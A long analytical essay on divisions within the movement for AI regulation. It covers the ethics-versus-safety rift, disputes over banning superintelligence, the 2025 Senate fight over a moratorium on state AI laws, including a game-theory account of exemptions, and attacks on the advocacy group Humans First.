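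Two other cases are closer to lobbying. The packaging industry and companies such as Coca-Cola created Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements blamed litter on individuals. Plastics companies founded the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, which promoted recycling, though less than 10 percent of plastic gets recycled. Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns split environmentalists between those who wanted to clean up or recycle now and those who wanted less packaging or plastic to be produced. They do not measure whether the split weakened the movement. They also picked cases in which the divided side lost, and a test of their argument would need to include divided movements that won. They call the evidence preliminary.

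For AI, they collected remarks by industry figures that could encourage each of the five weaknesses. Their example of complacency is the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They list under defeatism a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. They concede that the quotations do not prove any intent to divide. The labels also assume that the speakers are wrong, since saying a movement cannot win is defeatist only if the movement can win.

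### AI ethics and AI safety

Park and Tegmark wanted to explain, among other things, infighting between people who prioritize present harms and people who prioritize future harms. Among researchers, these priorities correspond to the fields of AI ethics and AI safety.

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and many people who worked on AI policy criticised it. Tegmark co-founded the institute, so he was a party to the dispute he modelled.

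The critics' main complaint, the distraction argument, is that safety advocates spend limited money, talent and public attention on an unlikely catastrophe while AI harms people today. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the result as deferred justice, because marginalised people have to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that tries to calm the dispute, adds that talk of extinction makes AI companies' products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits and can help the companies shape regulation. Some critics would work with safety advocates more readily if the advocates admitted this.

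Safety advocates reply that if AI systems could one day escape control, fixing only today's harms would do little to prevent a much larger disaster. Some also dispute that safety work gets more than its share of the money. Those who focus on today's harms face an engineering complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. It holds that a call for "justice" may be right and still give a programmer nothing specific to change in a model.

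California's record in 2024 is a rough test of the distraction argument as it applies to legislation. The state enacted a series of AI laws on other topics that year, while Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risk. Safety advocates evidently did not stop legislators from acting on present harms. But this is one state in one year, and we can't tell from it how many more such laws would have passed if nobody had been talking about extinction.

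Much of the argument depends on how likely uncontrollable AI is, which *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies as arguably the main difference between the camps. Money spent on preventing it is wasted if the chance is negligible, but ignoring it is reckless if the chance is substantial. Neither side can settle how to allocate resources without first settling how likely uncontrollable AI is.

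Newer evidence suggests that this difference may be smaller among researchers who are willing to meet. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical, governance and social researchers largely agreed on the severity of each of four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. However, Bo and her co-authors recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the camps together, and sorted people by discipline rather than by camp.

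The model also fits the rift between ethics researchers and safety advocates badly. Park and Tegmark's current and future victims face the same threat, the loss of their livelihoods, and would benefit from the same victory. Ethics researchers and safety advocates are concerned with different harms, and a law against biased hiring tools does nothing about engineered viruses. Some ethics researchers also suspect safety advocates of helping the companies, so the two groups disagree about who belongs to the movement. The model cannot represent that disagreement because it fixes the two sides before the first battle.

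### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists to classify each author as safety, ethics or mixed, then looked at who wrote with whom. In their main result, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

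Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties stayed within their camp. These two numbers produce the main figure of 83.1 percent overall if one counts only ties between single-camp authors. That figure needs caution because it leaves out the mixed group, which is 51 percent of all authors with at least two papers. The mixed label is loose, though, since one matching keyword from the other camp's list is enough to classify an author as mixed. The study shows that specialists mostly co-author within their own camp, but about half of the regular authors are not specialists in this sense.

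Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, but they still lie on 52.9 percent when the field labels are assigned at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general structure of academic networks, in which a few people write with many others.

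Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether researchers discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied this directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used a language model to score how far 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks made up 1.48 percent of ethics papers and 0.34 percent of safety papers.

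Open hostility is rare in published research, though the study did not cover social media, where much of the quarrel took place. A paper's failure to mention the other field is also weak evidence of a rift, since a paper on a narrow technical defect has no particular reason to discuss that field.

The scoring has a weakness too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, checked 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the language model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on them.

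The same study found many problems that researchers in both fields work on, including how a system reaches its decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and how to prevent misuse. The fields overlap most on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. They overlap very little on technical defences. About 20 percent of the disengaged papers dealt with making systems withstand attacks and other difficult conditions, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

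Solutions to a shared problem can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A bill that required such a method might please one ally and harm another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic research into how the two fields' safeguards interact, which would help a coalition find such conflicts before it publishes a draft.

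Bo and her colleagues' interviews suggest that method divides the researchers more than purpose does. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than social and governance researchers did. Yet one interviewee thought that across the two fields "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Another felt that the bridging conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

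This separation may matter less for a political alliance than for science. People who write a paper together have to agree on methods and evidence, but members of a blocking coalition do not. The separation does more harm to an enacting coalition, because few people in either field know the other well enough to spot a trade both could accept.

### Whether to build superintelligence

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark draws another dividing line, this time between two camps of AI safety advocates. One camp believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. The other wants nobody to race towards it.

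Two public statements show the split. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Tegmark later invited the heads of every leading American AI company to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but none did. According to Tegmark, an employee at one of these companies told him he would have signed but feared for his career.

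Tegmark also says that people who want to build superintelligence safely tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while those who oppose the race want binding standards like those for medicines. Anthropic fits this account poorly because its chief executive did not sign the 2025 statement, yet the company has helped to fund Public First and so supports stricter rules. It also has a commercial stake in those rules.

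Tegmark's decision to publicise a split may seem at odds with his own model, which favours unity. One commenter under his post defends him on the grounds that the earlier alliance was an illusion, because it grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who want to build it. Whether the split helps depends on what the coalition demands. If it demands a prohibition, the builders would lose from the movement's victory, so in the model's terms b is negative for them and unity with them is worthless. But a developer who wants to build carefully could gain from an independent audit, and would then be a useful ally.

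Other commenters objected to sorting people into camps. One feared that naming the camps would deepen the divide between them, and pointed out that "never build it" and "don't build it until it is safe" are different positions. Others replied that both groups want a halt now and can postpone the rest of the argument. But someone who hopes for safe superintelligence eventually might oppose measures that would rule it out permanently.

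An OpenAI employee refused to sign the 2025 statement because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, and he expected a ban to drive development into secrecy. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 statement, rejected the condition that the public must want superintelligence. He noted that seat-belt laws were once unpopular too.

Tegmark responds to complaints about vague wording by saying that experts can settle the details once the political will exists. As with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, leaving the details for later makes signatures easier to collect but postpones the question that most divides the signatories. People who want a permanent ban and people who want a temporary one can campaign for the same halt, but a law would have to specify what, if anything, ends it.

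## Splitting a coalition with concessions

The sponsor of a real bill can try to divide the groups against it by offering one of them a side payment, which the opponent in Park and Tegmark's model never does. A side payment is a benefit, such as an exemption in the bill, given in return for support or silence. Politicians also use side payments for good causes. In an example from Chen and Zápal's *Sequential Vote Buying* (2019), Lyndon Johnson persuaded Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana, to support the Civil Rights Act by offering him a NASA research facility at Purdue University.

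Halleck got something substantial for his vote. A sponsor can sometimes concede far less, because each opponent fears that the others will settle and leave it with nothing. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) analyses such tactics with two standard games. In the stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter whose partners leave goes hungry, so each may settle for a hare he can catch alone. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, each player gains by cheating today, but the prospect of losing the others' cooperation later can deter cheating. The paper then adds an outsider who would suffer if the players cooperated, and who can bribe them, penalise them or sabotage their communication.

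### How a small exemption can defeat three groups

Suppose a bill would cost each of three groups 10, and any two of them can block it. The sponsor offers each group an exemption worth 2, which pays only if the bill passes. What a group should do depends on the other two:

| What the other two groups do | Its result if it accepts | Its result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| One accepts and one refuses | −8 | 0 |
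| Both accept | −8 | −10 |

If one of the other two groups accepts and the other refuses, the group's own choice decides whether the bill passes. Accepting would leave it with −8 and refusing with 0, so it refuses. If both of the others accept, the bill passes anyway, and the group accepts because −8 is better than −10. Two outcomes are therefore stable. If the groups expect each other to refuse, they all refuse and lose nothing. If they expect each other to accept, they all accept and lose 24 in total.

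A group needs to be quite pessimistic to accept so little. Say it thinks each of the others will accept with probability p, independently of the other. Accepting gains it 2 if both do, which has probability p², and costs it 8 if exactly one does, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It should accept only if p is above 8/9, or about 0.89. For an exemption worth e, the threshold is

p = (20 − 2e)/(20 − e).

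An exemption worth 5 lowers the threshold to 0.67, and one worth 8 lowers it to 0.33. Doubts about whether the exemption will hold raise the threshold. If a group sees a 50% chance that courts will ignore an exemption worth 2, the exemption's expected value is 1 and the threshold is about 0.95.

Public pledges matter because they change p. In this example, one pledge is enough if everyone believes it. Once one group is certain to refuse, neither of the others can end up in the bottom row of the table, the only row where accepting is better than refusing.

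A sponsor who can approach the groups one at a time has a better chance of passing the bill. Chen and Zápal study a leader who needs a certain number of votes from people who all dislike her policy. Their result implies that, with the three groups, the bill passes if it is worth more than 20 to the sponsor, and the sponsor pays almost nothing. If the first group refuses, the sponsor can still afford to pay each of the other two its full loss of 10. Refusing would only delay the bill, so a patient group accepts a token payment. The second group also accepts one, because the sponsor could turn to the third.

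That result holds for promises that the sponsor keeps only if a vote takes place, such as an exemption written into the bill. Concessions made in advance, such as campaigning for a member of Congress, work for a less eager sponsor too. If the bill is worth 15 to the sponsor, the first group can demand the full 10, since its refusal would end the attempt. But once the sponsor has made that concession, it has good reason to continue, and the second group settles for almost nothing.

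In Chen and Zápal's main model, members care about the outcome and their payment, but not about how they vote. Senators have to defend their votes to constituents, which should make them harder to win over with a token concession.

Experiments also suggest that informal promises to stand together are fragile. In Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009), participants played a seller trying to keep out a rival by signing buyers to exclusive contracts. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely. But among buyers who could talk, exclusion became more likely when the seller could offer them different terms. An exemption for one group likewise offers members of a coalition different terms.

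Che and Spier (2007), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, suggest a stronger defence for people suing the same defendant, agreeing to reject discriminatory offers. A political coalition could similarly pledge to reject any exemption that leaves a partner out. Keeping offers secret doesn't necessarily help the sponsor. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone sees them, but not when they are private and each recipient of a surprising offer assumes that the others' offers are unchanged. The text of a bill is public, so every group can see who else would be exempt.

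### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Few people noticed at first. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and said afterwards that she would otherwise have voted no.

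Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill of this type needs only a majority, as long as its contents concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to funding. According to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025), he first proposed to block states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. A later version blocked them only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found on 21 June that the provision could stay in the bill, according to CFO Dive.

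Cruz had in effect replaced a penalty with a bribe. The new fund was 1.2 percent as large as the old one, so a state could have turned it down more easily. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, disputed that states would have a choice. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she argued that the Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money and the moratorium with it.

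Opponents of the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules had very little in common. They included the Teamsters union, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the youth-led safety group Encode. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that ten years was "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology, and that without a federal plan there would be no national policy as a backstop. Anthropic had a commercial stake, since the moratorium would have freed it and its competitors from state rules.

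Seventeen Republican governors also objected. In a letter that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas sent to congressional leaders, they backed the budget bill as a whole and President Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but said they could not accept a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens." By 27 June, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described a rare alliance of Democrats and hardline Republicans.

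Axios (2025) calculated that if every Democratic senator voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would have to join them. Woolf names Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was planning her own amendment to remove the moratorium, would have been the fourth.

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn. The moratorium would last five years and exempt several kinds of law, including laws on child online safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Tennessee had passed a law of the latter kind, the ELVIS Act, in 2024 to protect songwriters and performers from unauthorised AI imitations. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn dropped her amendment. She said she wanted to avoid decimating the progress that states like hers had made. A group in the bottom row of the table reasons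 this way, because the bill will pass anyway and an exemption is better than nothing, though Blackburn did not say she expected to lose.

The groups the deal was meant to satisfy rejected it almost immediately. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects their statements. Cantwell's side chose which statements to publish, so they are good evidence of who objected but not of how many groups were satisfied.

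| Group | What the deal offered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriters | Exemption for laws on name, image, voice and likeness | Songwriters of North America objected to any moratorium |
| Child-safety groups | Exemption for laws on child online safety and sexual abuse material | Common Sense Media complained that nobody had consulted it; the Kids Code Coalition wanted the whole ban removed |
| State legislators | Five years instead of ten | The National Conference of State Legislatures restated its strong opposition |
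| Unions | Five years instead of ten | The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, called the new text worse than the old one |
| Civil rights groups | Five years instead of ten | The American Civil Liberties Union said the ban would still weaken protection from discrimination |

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She then joined Cantwell in supporting an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

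### Why the offer failed

Blackburn's stated reason was that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." On the night of the deal, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) had pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the listed laws were exempt only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so it probably fails that test. The condition came after a comma at the end of the list, which Arnold and Bullock thought strongly suggested that it applied to every item. Even if a court might have read the clause differently, companies could probably have sued to test it.

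The earlier text had exempted generally applicable laws without this test, so the concession could leave some groups worse off. The AFL-CIO made this complaint about common law, the judge-made rules that let people sue for wrongs such as negligence. Cantwell's office added that the exemption would not cover old laws on automated telephone calls, because they single out machines. Arkansas has had such a law since 1981.

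Supporters read the clause more favorably. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the deal only named a few more examples of laws that the moratorium already left alone. But the concession had to convince child-safety groups, which already distrusted the companies, and an exemption whose meaning depended on a comma and a future lawsuit was unlikely to do so.

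Bad drafting does not explain everything, though, because Blackburn could have asked for better drafting. When Axios asked whether further changes were being negotiated, her spokesperson said she now wanted the provision removed. In her own statement she asked for much more than a redraft, saying that states should remain free to act until Congress had passed a children's online safety law and a privacy framework. Better drafting would not have satisfied the songwriters either, since they objected to any moratorium. However, the vote was only hours away, which left little time to redraft anything, so her refusal to keep negotiating is weaker evidence than it seems that she objected to more than the drafting.

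Another explanation is that Blackburn left the deal under pressure from her own side. Woolf writes that it collapsed after Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and others contacted her office in outrage. Cruz also blamed "outside interests". He said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement", so Blackburn had some reason to fear that leaving it would hurt her politically. But Bannon was speaking for a part of Trump's base that distrusts the technology companies, which made leaving less risky.

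The governors probably had their influence before Blackburn left the deal. They had already written to Congress when she accepted it, so their letter cannot by itself explain why she withdrew a day later. By writing it, they showed that Republicans could oppose the moratorium and still be loyal to the president.

The political pressure is hard to separate from the objections to the drafting, because both made the same point. On Bannon's programme, he and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis attacked a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the protections for children and creators. Arnold and Bullock's argument about the ELVIS Act appeared in the committee's release and in a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The legal analysis gave very different groups the same objection quickly enough for it to reach Blackburn before the vote. More than 130 organisations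 signed a joint statement making much the same point about the clause.

This fits the three-group example fairly well. The refusals were public and came from groups that had just received an offer, so nobody could still believe that the others were giving in. Blackburn could also see that her vote might decide the outcome. If Hawley, Paul and Johnson had been the only other Republicans to join all 47 senators on the Democratic side, the vote to remove the moratorium would have tied at 50 to 50 and failed without her, and passed with her. But nobody has published a count of how Republicans planned to vote, and others may also have planned to vote for removal.

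The final margin is much weaker evidence of the opposition's strength. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied on the issue, recalled that around one in the morning everyone realised that "the votes weren't there" for the moratorium. After that, a Republican who liked the idea gained nothing by defending it on the record. Cruz acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" before backing the amendment himself. Most of the 52 Republicans who voted for removal were therefore probably joining a result that the Democrats and a few Republican rebels had already settled. The 99 senators who voted for removal should not all be expected to defend state AI laws next time.

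### Exemptions in later proposals

*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the two main instructions in President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. Senators had no vote on the order, so Trump did not have to offer anyone concessions to win support for it.

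The order nevertheless named exemptions for the planned law. Section 8 barred the advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The order kept the child-safety exemption from the Cruz and Blackburn deal and left out the one for performers' likenesses, although it allowed for other topics. The data-centre exemption was new, and would appeal to towns that want a say over what gets built nearby.

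Child-safety groups had reason to discount this promise, because it limited only what the advisers could recommend. Congress could ignore it, and the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. Republicans including Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to the order despite the promise.

Blackburn, meanwhile, was working on a bill that came closer to what she had demanded in July 2025. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce the Trump America AI Act, which would set one federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities." Unlike an exemption, which lets a group keep its state laws, a federal protection replaces them. It also covers people in states that never passed such laws, but the group then depends on Congress to update it. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes internet tools for children, thought Trump's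 whole coalition apart from its technology donors could support the bill. Blackburn said technology companies contacted her "every single day" to push back.

The original FRONTIER Act could have divided the 2025 alliance without a list of exemptions, because its ceiling on state rules covered only a few duties on developers. Songwriters, child-safety groups and unions would have kept most of the state laws they care about, while groups that want stronger state rules on catastrophic risk would have borne nearly all of the loss. For the first three, this is like cutting a group's loss from 10 to almost 0 in the three-group example. A group that loses so little has little reason to resist, whatever it expects its partners to do, unless it fears that the next federal law will reach its own issue. Representative Trahan later proposed turning the ceiling into a floor, which would remove most of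 the loss for the catastrophic-risk groups as well.

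## Splitting a coalition along party and social lines

Unlike a side payment, which changes what a group would get from a bill, a wedge can leave the bill alone and make it more damaging for the group to be seen with its allies. Suppose a conservative church network and a progressive union both want the government to test AI models before release. An opponent who cannot convince the churches that testing is a bad idea can tell them that the left invented it. Church members then ask why their leaders are helping the other side, and friendly politicians stop returning the leaders' calls. The leaders may leave the alliance, or keep campaigning under a new name without the union, even though nobody has changed their mind about testing.

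The label has to name a group that the target's supporters distrust. Calling the campaign left-wing would not lose the union any support among its members. The label also has to be believable, which is easier if the coalition has a real connection to that group that it has not talked about.

### Two studies of wedges

The political scientist William Riker collected manoeuvres of this kind in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He coined "heresthetic" for winning by changing the choices people face, without persuading them. One of his cases is a 1956 bill to give federal money for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from Harlem, proposed withholding the money from segregated schools. Northern Democrats could support both the money and the condition, but southern Democrats wanted the money only without the condition. Many Republicans who opposed the spending voted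 for Powell's amendment and then against the amended bill, which failed. Powell sincerely wanted to end segregation, so the people who exploit a divisive issue need not be the ones who raise it.

Riker's evidence is a set of stories, mostly about manoeuvres that worked. Some later political scientists doubt that the school bill would have passed even without the amendment.

In *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields studied people who disagreed with their own party on an issue they cared about, such as Republicans who supported stem-cell research. In surveys from presidential campaigns, these cross-pressured voters were more likely than other partisans to waver or defect. In 2004 the campaigns raised divisive issues more in direct mail, which they could send to selected households, than in television advertisements. The surveys are stronger evidence of who defects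 than of whether a campaign's message caused the defection.

A Republican who worries about AI is cross-pressured between that worry and loyalty to the White House. Safety advocates want the worry to outweigh the loyalty, and their opponents want the opposite. A label such as "effective altruist" helps the opponents by making the worry seem like a Democratic one.

### How Humans First began

Humans First grew out of talks between Joe Allen, a populist conservative, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Allen had covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme, War Room, where he attacked transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond the human condition. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought warnings that it would could be the basis of a social movement.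 In the summer of 2025 he began discussing one with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. Transformer cites NBC's reporting that CAIS incubated the group and lent it money, which the group was to repay from individual donations.

People at CAIS asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, who could run the conservative half of the group. He suggested Amy Kremer, who had founded several pro-Trump groups and helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left half. The group launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement.

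The left half seems to have been more visible at first, at least in New York. Spitfire News describes an early meeting in a church where the audience appeared to lean liberal. The three Humans First organisers who spoke all had backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

The joint arrangement lasted about a month. In April the group announced that it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The left-wing half was to become a separate organisation.

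### The charge that it was a front

By then the group had a critic on the right. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* mentions a March article in which Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, claimed that an effective altruist "machine" had infiltrated conservatives. Schachtel has a stake in the dispute because he is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-technology advocacy group.

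The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that two CAIS employees incorporated Humans First without publicising where they worked. CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Staff of organisations with ties to effective altruism also filled Humans First's early Instagram account.

Other reports support much of this. Fox News Digital reviewed incorporation records that list CAIS staff as the group's first employees, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers and AI* (2026), itself a hostile article. Transformer gives a similar figure for the grants, more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer discloses in its article that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

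Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. That may be literally true, but the group borrowed from an organisation that his money had helped build, and it had not repaid the loan when Kremer spoke to Transformer. She declined to say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Her point about timing is true only in a narrow sense, because although the group was a separate legal entity from January, CAIS staff had founded it and CAIS had helped look for someone to do her job.

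The funding is not enough to support The Dossier's claim that Humans First is a vehicle for censorship, because a loan does not show that the lender dictates policy. At the New York meeting, the group promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested. A front for his interests would be unlikely to promote such a pledge. The Dossier also allows that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have reached their views on AI sincerely, which weakens its claim that the movement is fake.

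### Did the attack cause the split?

According to Transformer, the criticism was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington but seems to have played a significant role in the April rebrand. The timing fits, since Schachtel's article appeared in March. The critics included people with access to President Trump, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and Trump has tended to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. An organisation that wanted to influence him therefore had a good reason to drop its left wing. However, Transformer quotes nobody from the group saying that the criticism was the reason for the rebrand.

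Kremer gives practical reasons for the split. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and use different vocabularies. She also told Transformer that supporters of the two halves disagreed about Trump, and that a movement's leaders achieve nothing if the people they work with don't trust them.

These differences are real, but they already existed in March, when the founders created two wings to deal with them. Something must have changed within a month, perhaps because of the attack or the experience of trying to run the group. Kremer's argument about trust also overlaps with the explanation she resists, because a label like "effective altruist front" works by making conservatives distrust their leaders' partners. The attack probably hastened a separation that was already likely, but the public evidence is too limited to say more.

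The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a rough comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasting that Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. That alliance also drew attacks from the pro-technology right but did not break up publicly. However, its members only had to sign a text, not share a name, a budget or a chair, so they had less to explain to their own supporters.

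The campaign against Humans First continued after the split. In July 2026, on the eve of the group's national day of protest against data centres, The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* said that many of the local organisers came from the far left. The Fox News Digital review found that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party was organising one of the protests. The Daily Wire, another conservative outlet, described a mix of ideologies presented as populism. Critics had attacked the group's founders and funders before the rebrand, and now they attacked the volunteers as well. An open call for protests will attract left-wing opponents of data centres, so a larger turnout from both parties gives critics more evidence that the conservative label is false.

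At one of those protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. None of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand, worried that Humans First also stood for causes they opposed. Such worries can therefore divide the coalition on the left as well, though Spaziani dismissed them because she cared about the local data centre.

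One protest is a small sample, but it shows that the astroturfing charge involves two separate questions, whether the participants were genuine and who funds the national group. The people protesting in Kenilworth were genuine participants who had their own grievance and had been pursuing it at council meetings. The national group has not said how much it borrowed or who else funds it.

It is also unclear how much the split helped the group's opponents. Allen left the joint organisation because he wanted no party label, and McCoy left while the left half was still becoming independent. The conservative half hired six advisers and staff, many with experience in Trump's campaigns or his movement, and lobbied Congress. If both halves keep demanding the same rule, the opponents have gained little, at least until the halves have to agree on the text of a bill.

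### Why effective altruists make a convenient target

Effective altruists, many of whom like technology, are an odd choice of enemy for people who want less regulation. Populists who want to protect jobs from AI are often more hostile to technology. Leicht, writing in late 2025, argues that Sacks could attack effective altruists without starting a fight inside his own party, because no senators identify with AI safety and the Republican Party has no effective altruists. In Leicht's account, powerful Republicans would have turned on Sacks if he had dismissed worries about jobs and children's mental health in the same way. Leicht also acknowledges that old Silicon Valley quarrels and the safety movement's mistakes played a part.

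Money makes the label more persuasive. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claims that effective altruists have spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover." The Washington Examiner reports that this total includes left-of-centre political causes and grants to non-profits, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy. The point about Republican lobbyists is a better argument for dividing the coalition, because conservatives might not have known about that connection. But hiring lobbyists from both parties is ordinary practice in Washington, and it doesn't show that the conservatives who worry about AI are insincere.

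### The same method aimed at the pro-technology right

Safety advocates have tried to split Trump's coalition too, by turning its populists against its technology investors. On 18 May 2026 more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser, sent him a letter organised by Humans First. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it called for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, and compared them to nuclear systems and aviation.

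The letter also appeals to party loyalty, but in support of testing. It praises Trump's leadership, calls the heads of AI companies "unelected elites" and presents testing as part of putting America first. A conservative who signs it can claim to be defending the president's supporters against the companies. Kremer makes the accusation more directly when she says that the big technology companies have "bought off everybody in Washington DC", so both sides are telling conservatives that billionaires control their opponents.

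The pro-technology side prevailed next. Three days after the letter, Trump postponed an executive order that would have let companies volunteer their models for government tests up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called Trump. Musk and Zuckerberg had a commercial stake because they run companies that develop AI models, but so did Anthropic and OpenAI, which favoured the voluntary system. Sacks reportedly feared that a later administration could make it compulsory.

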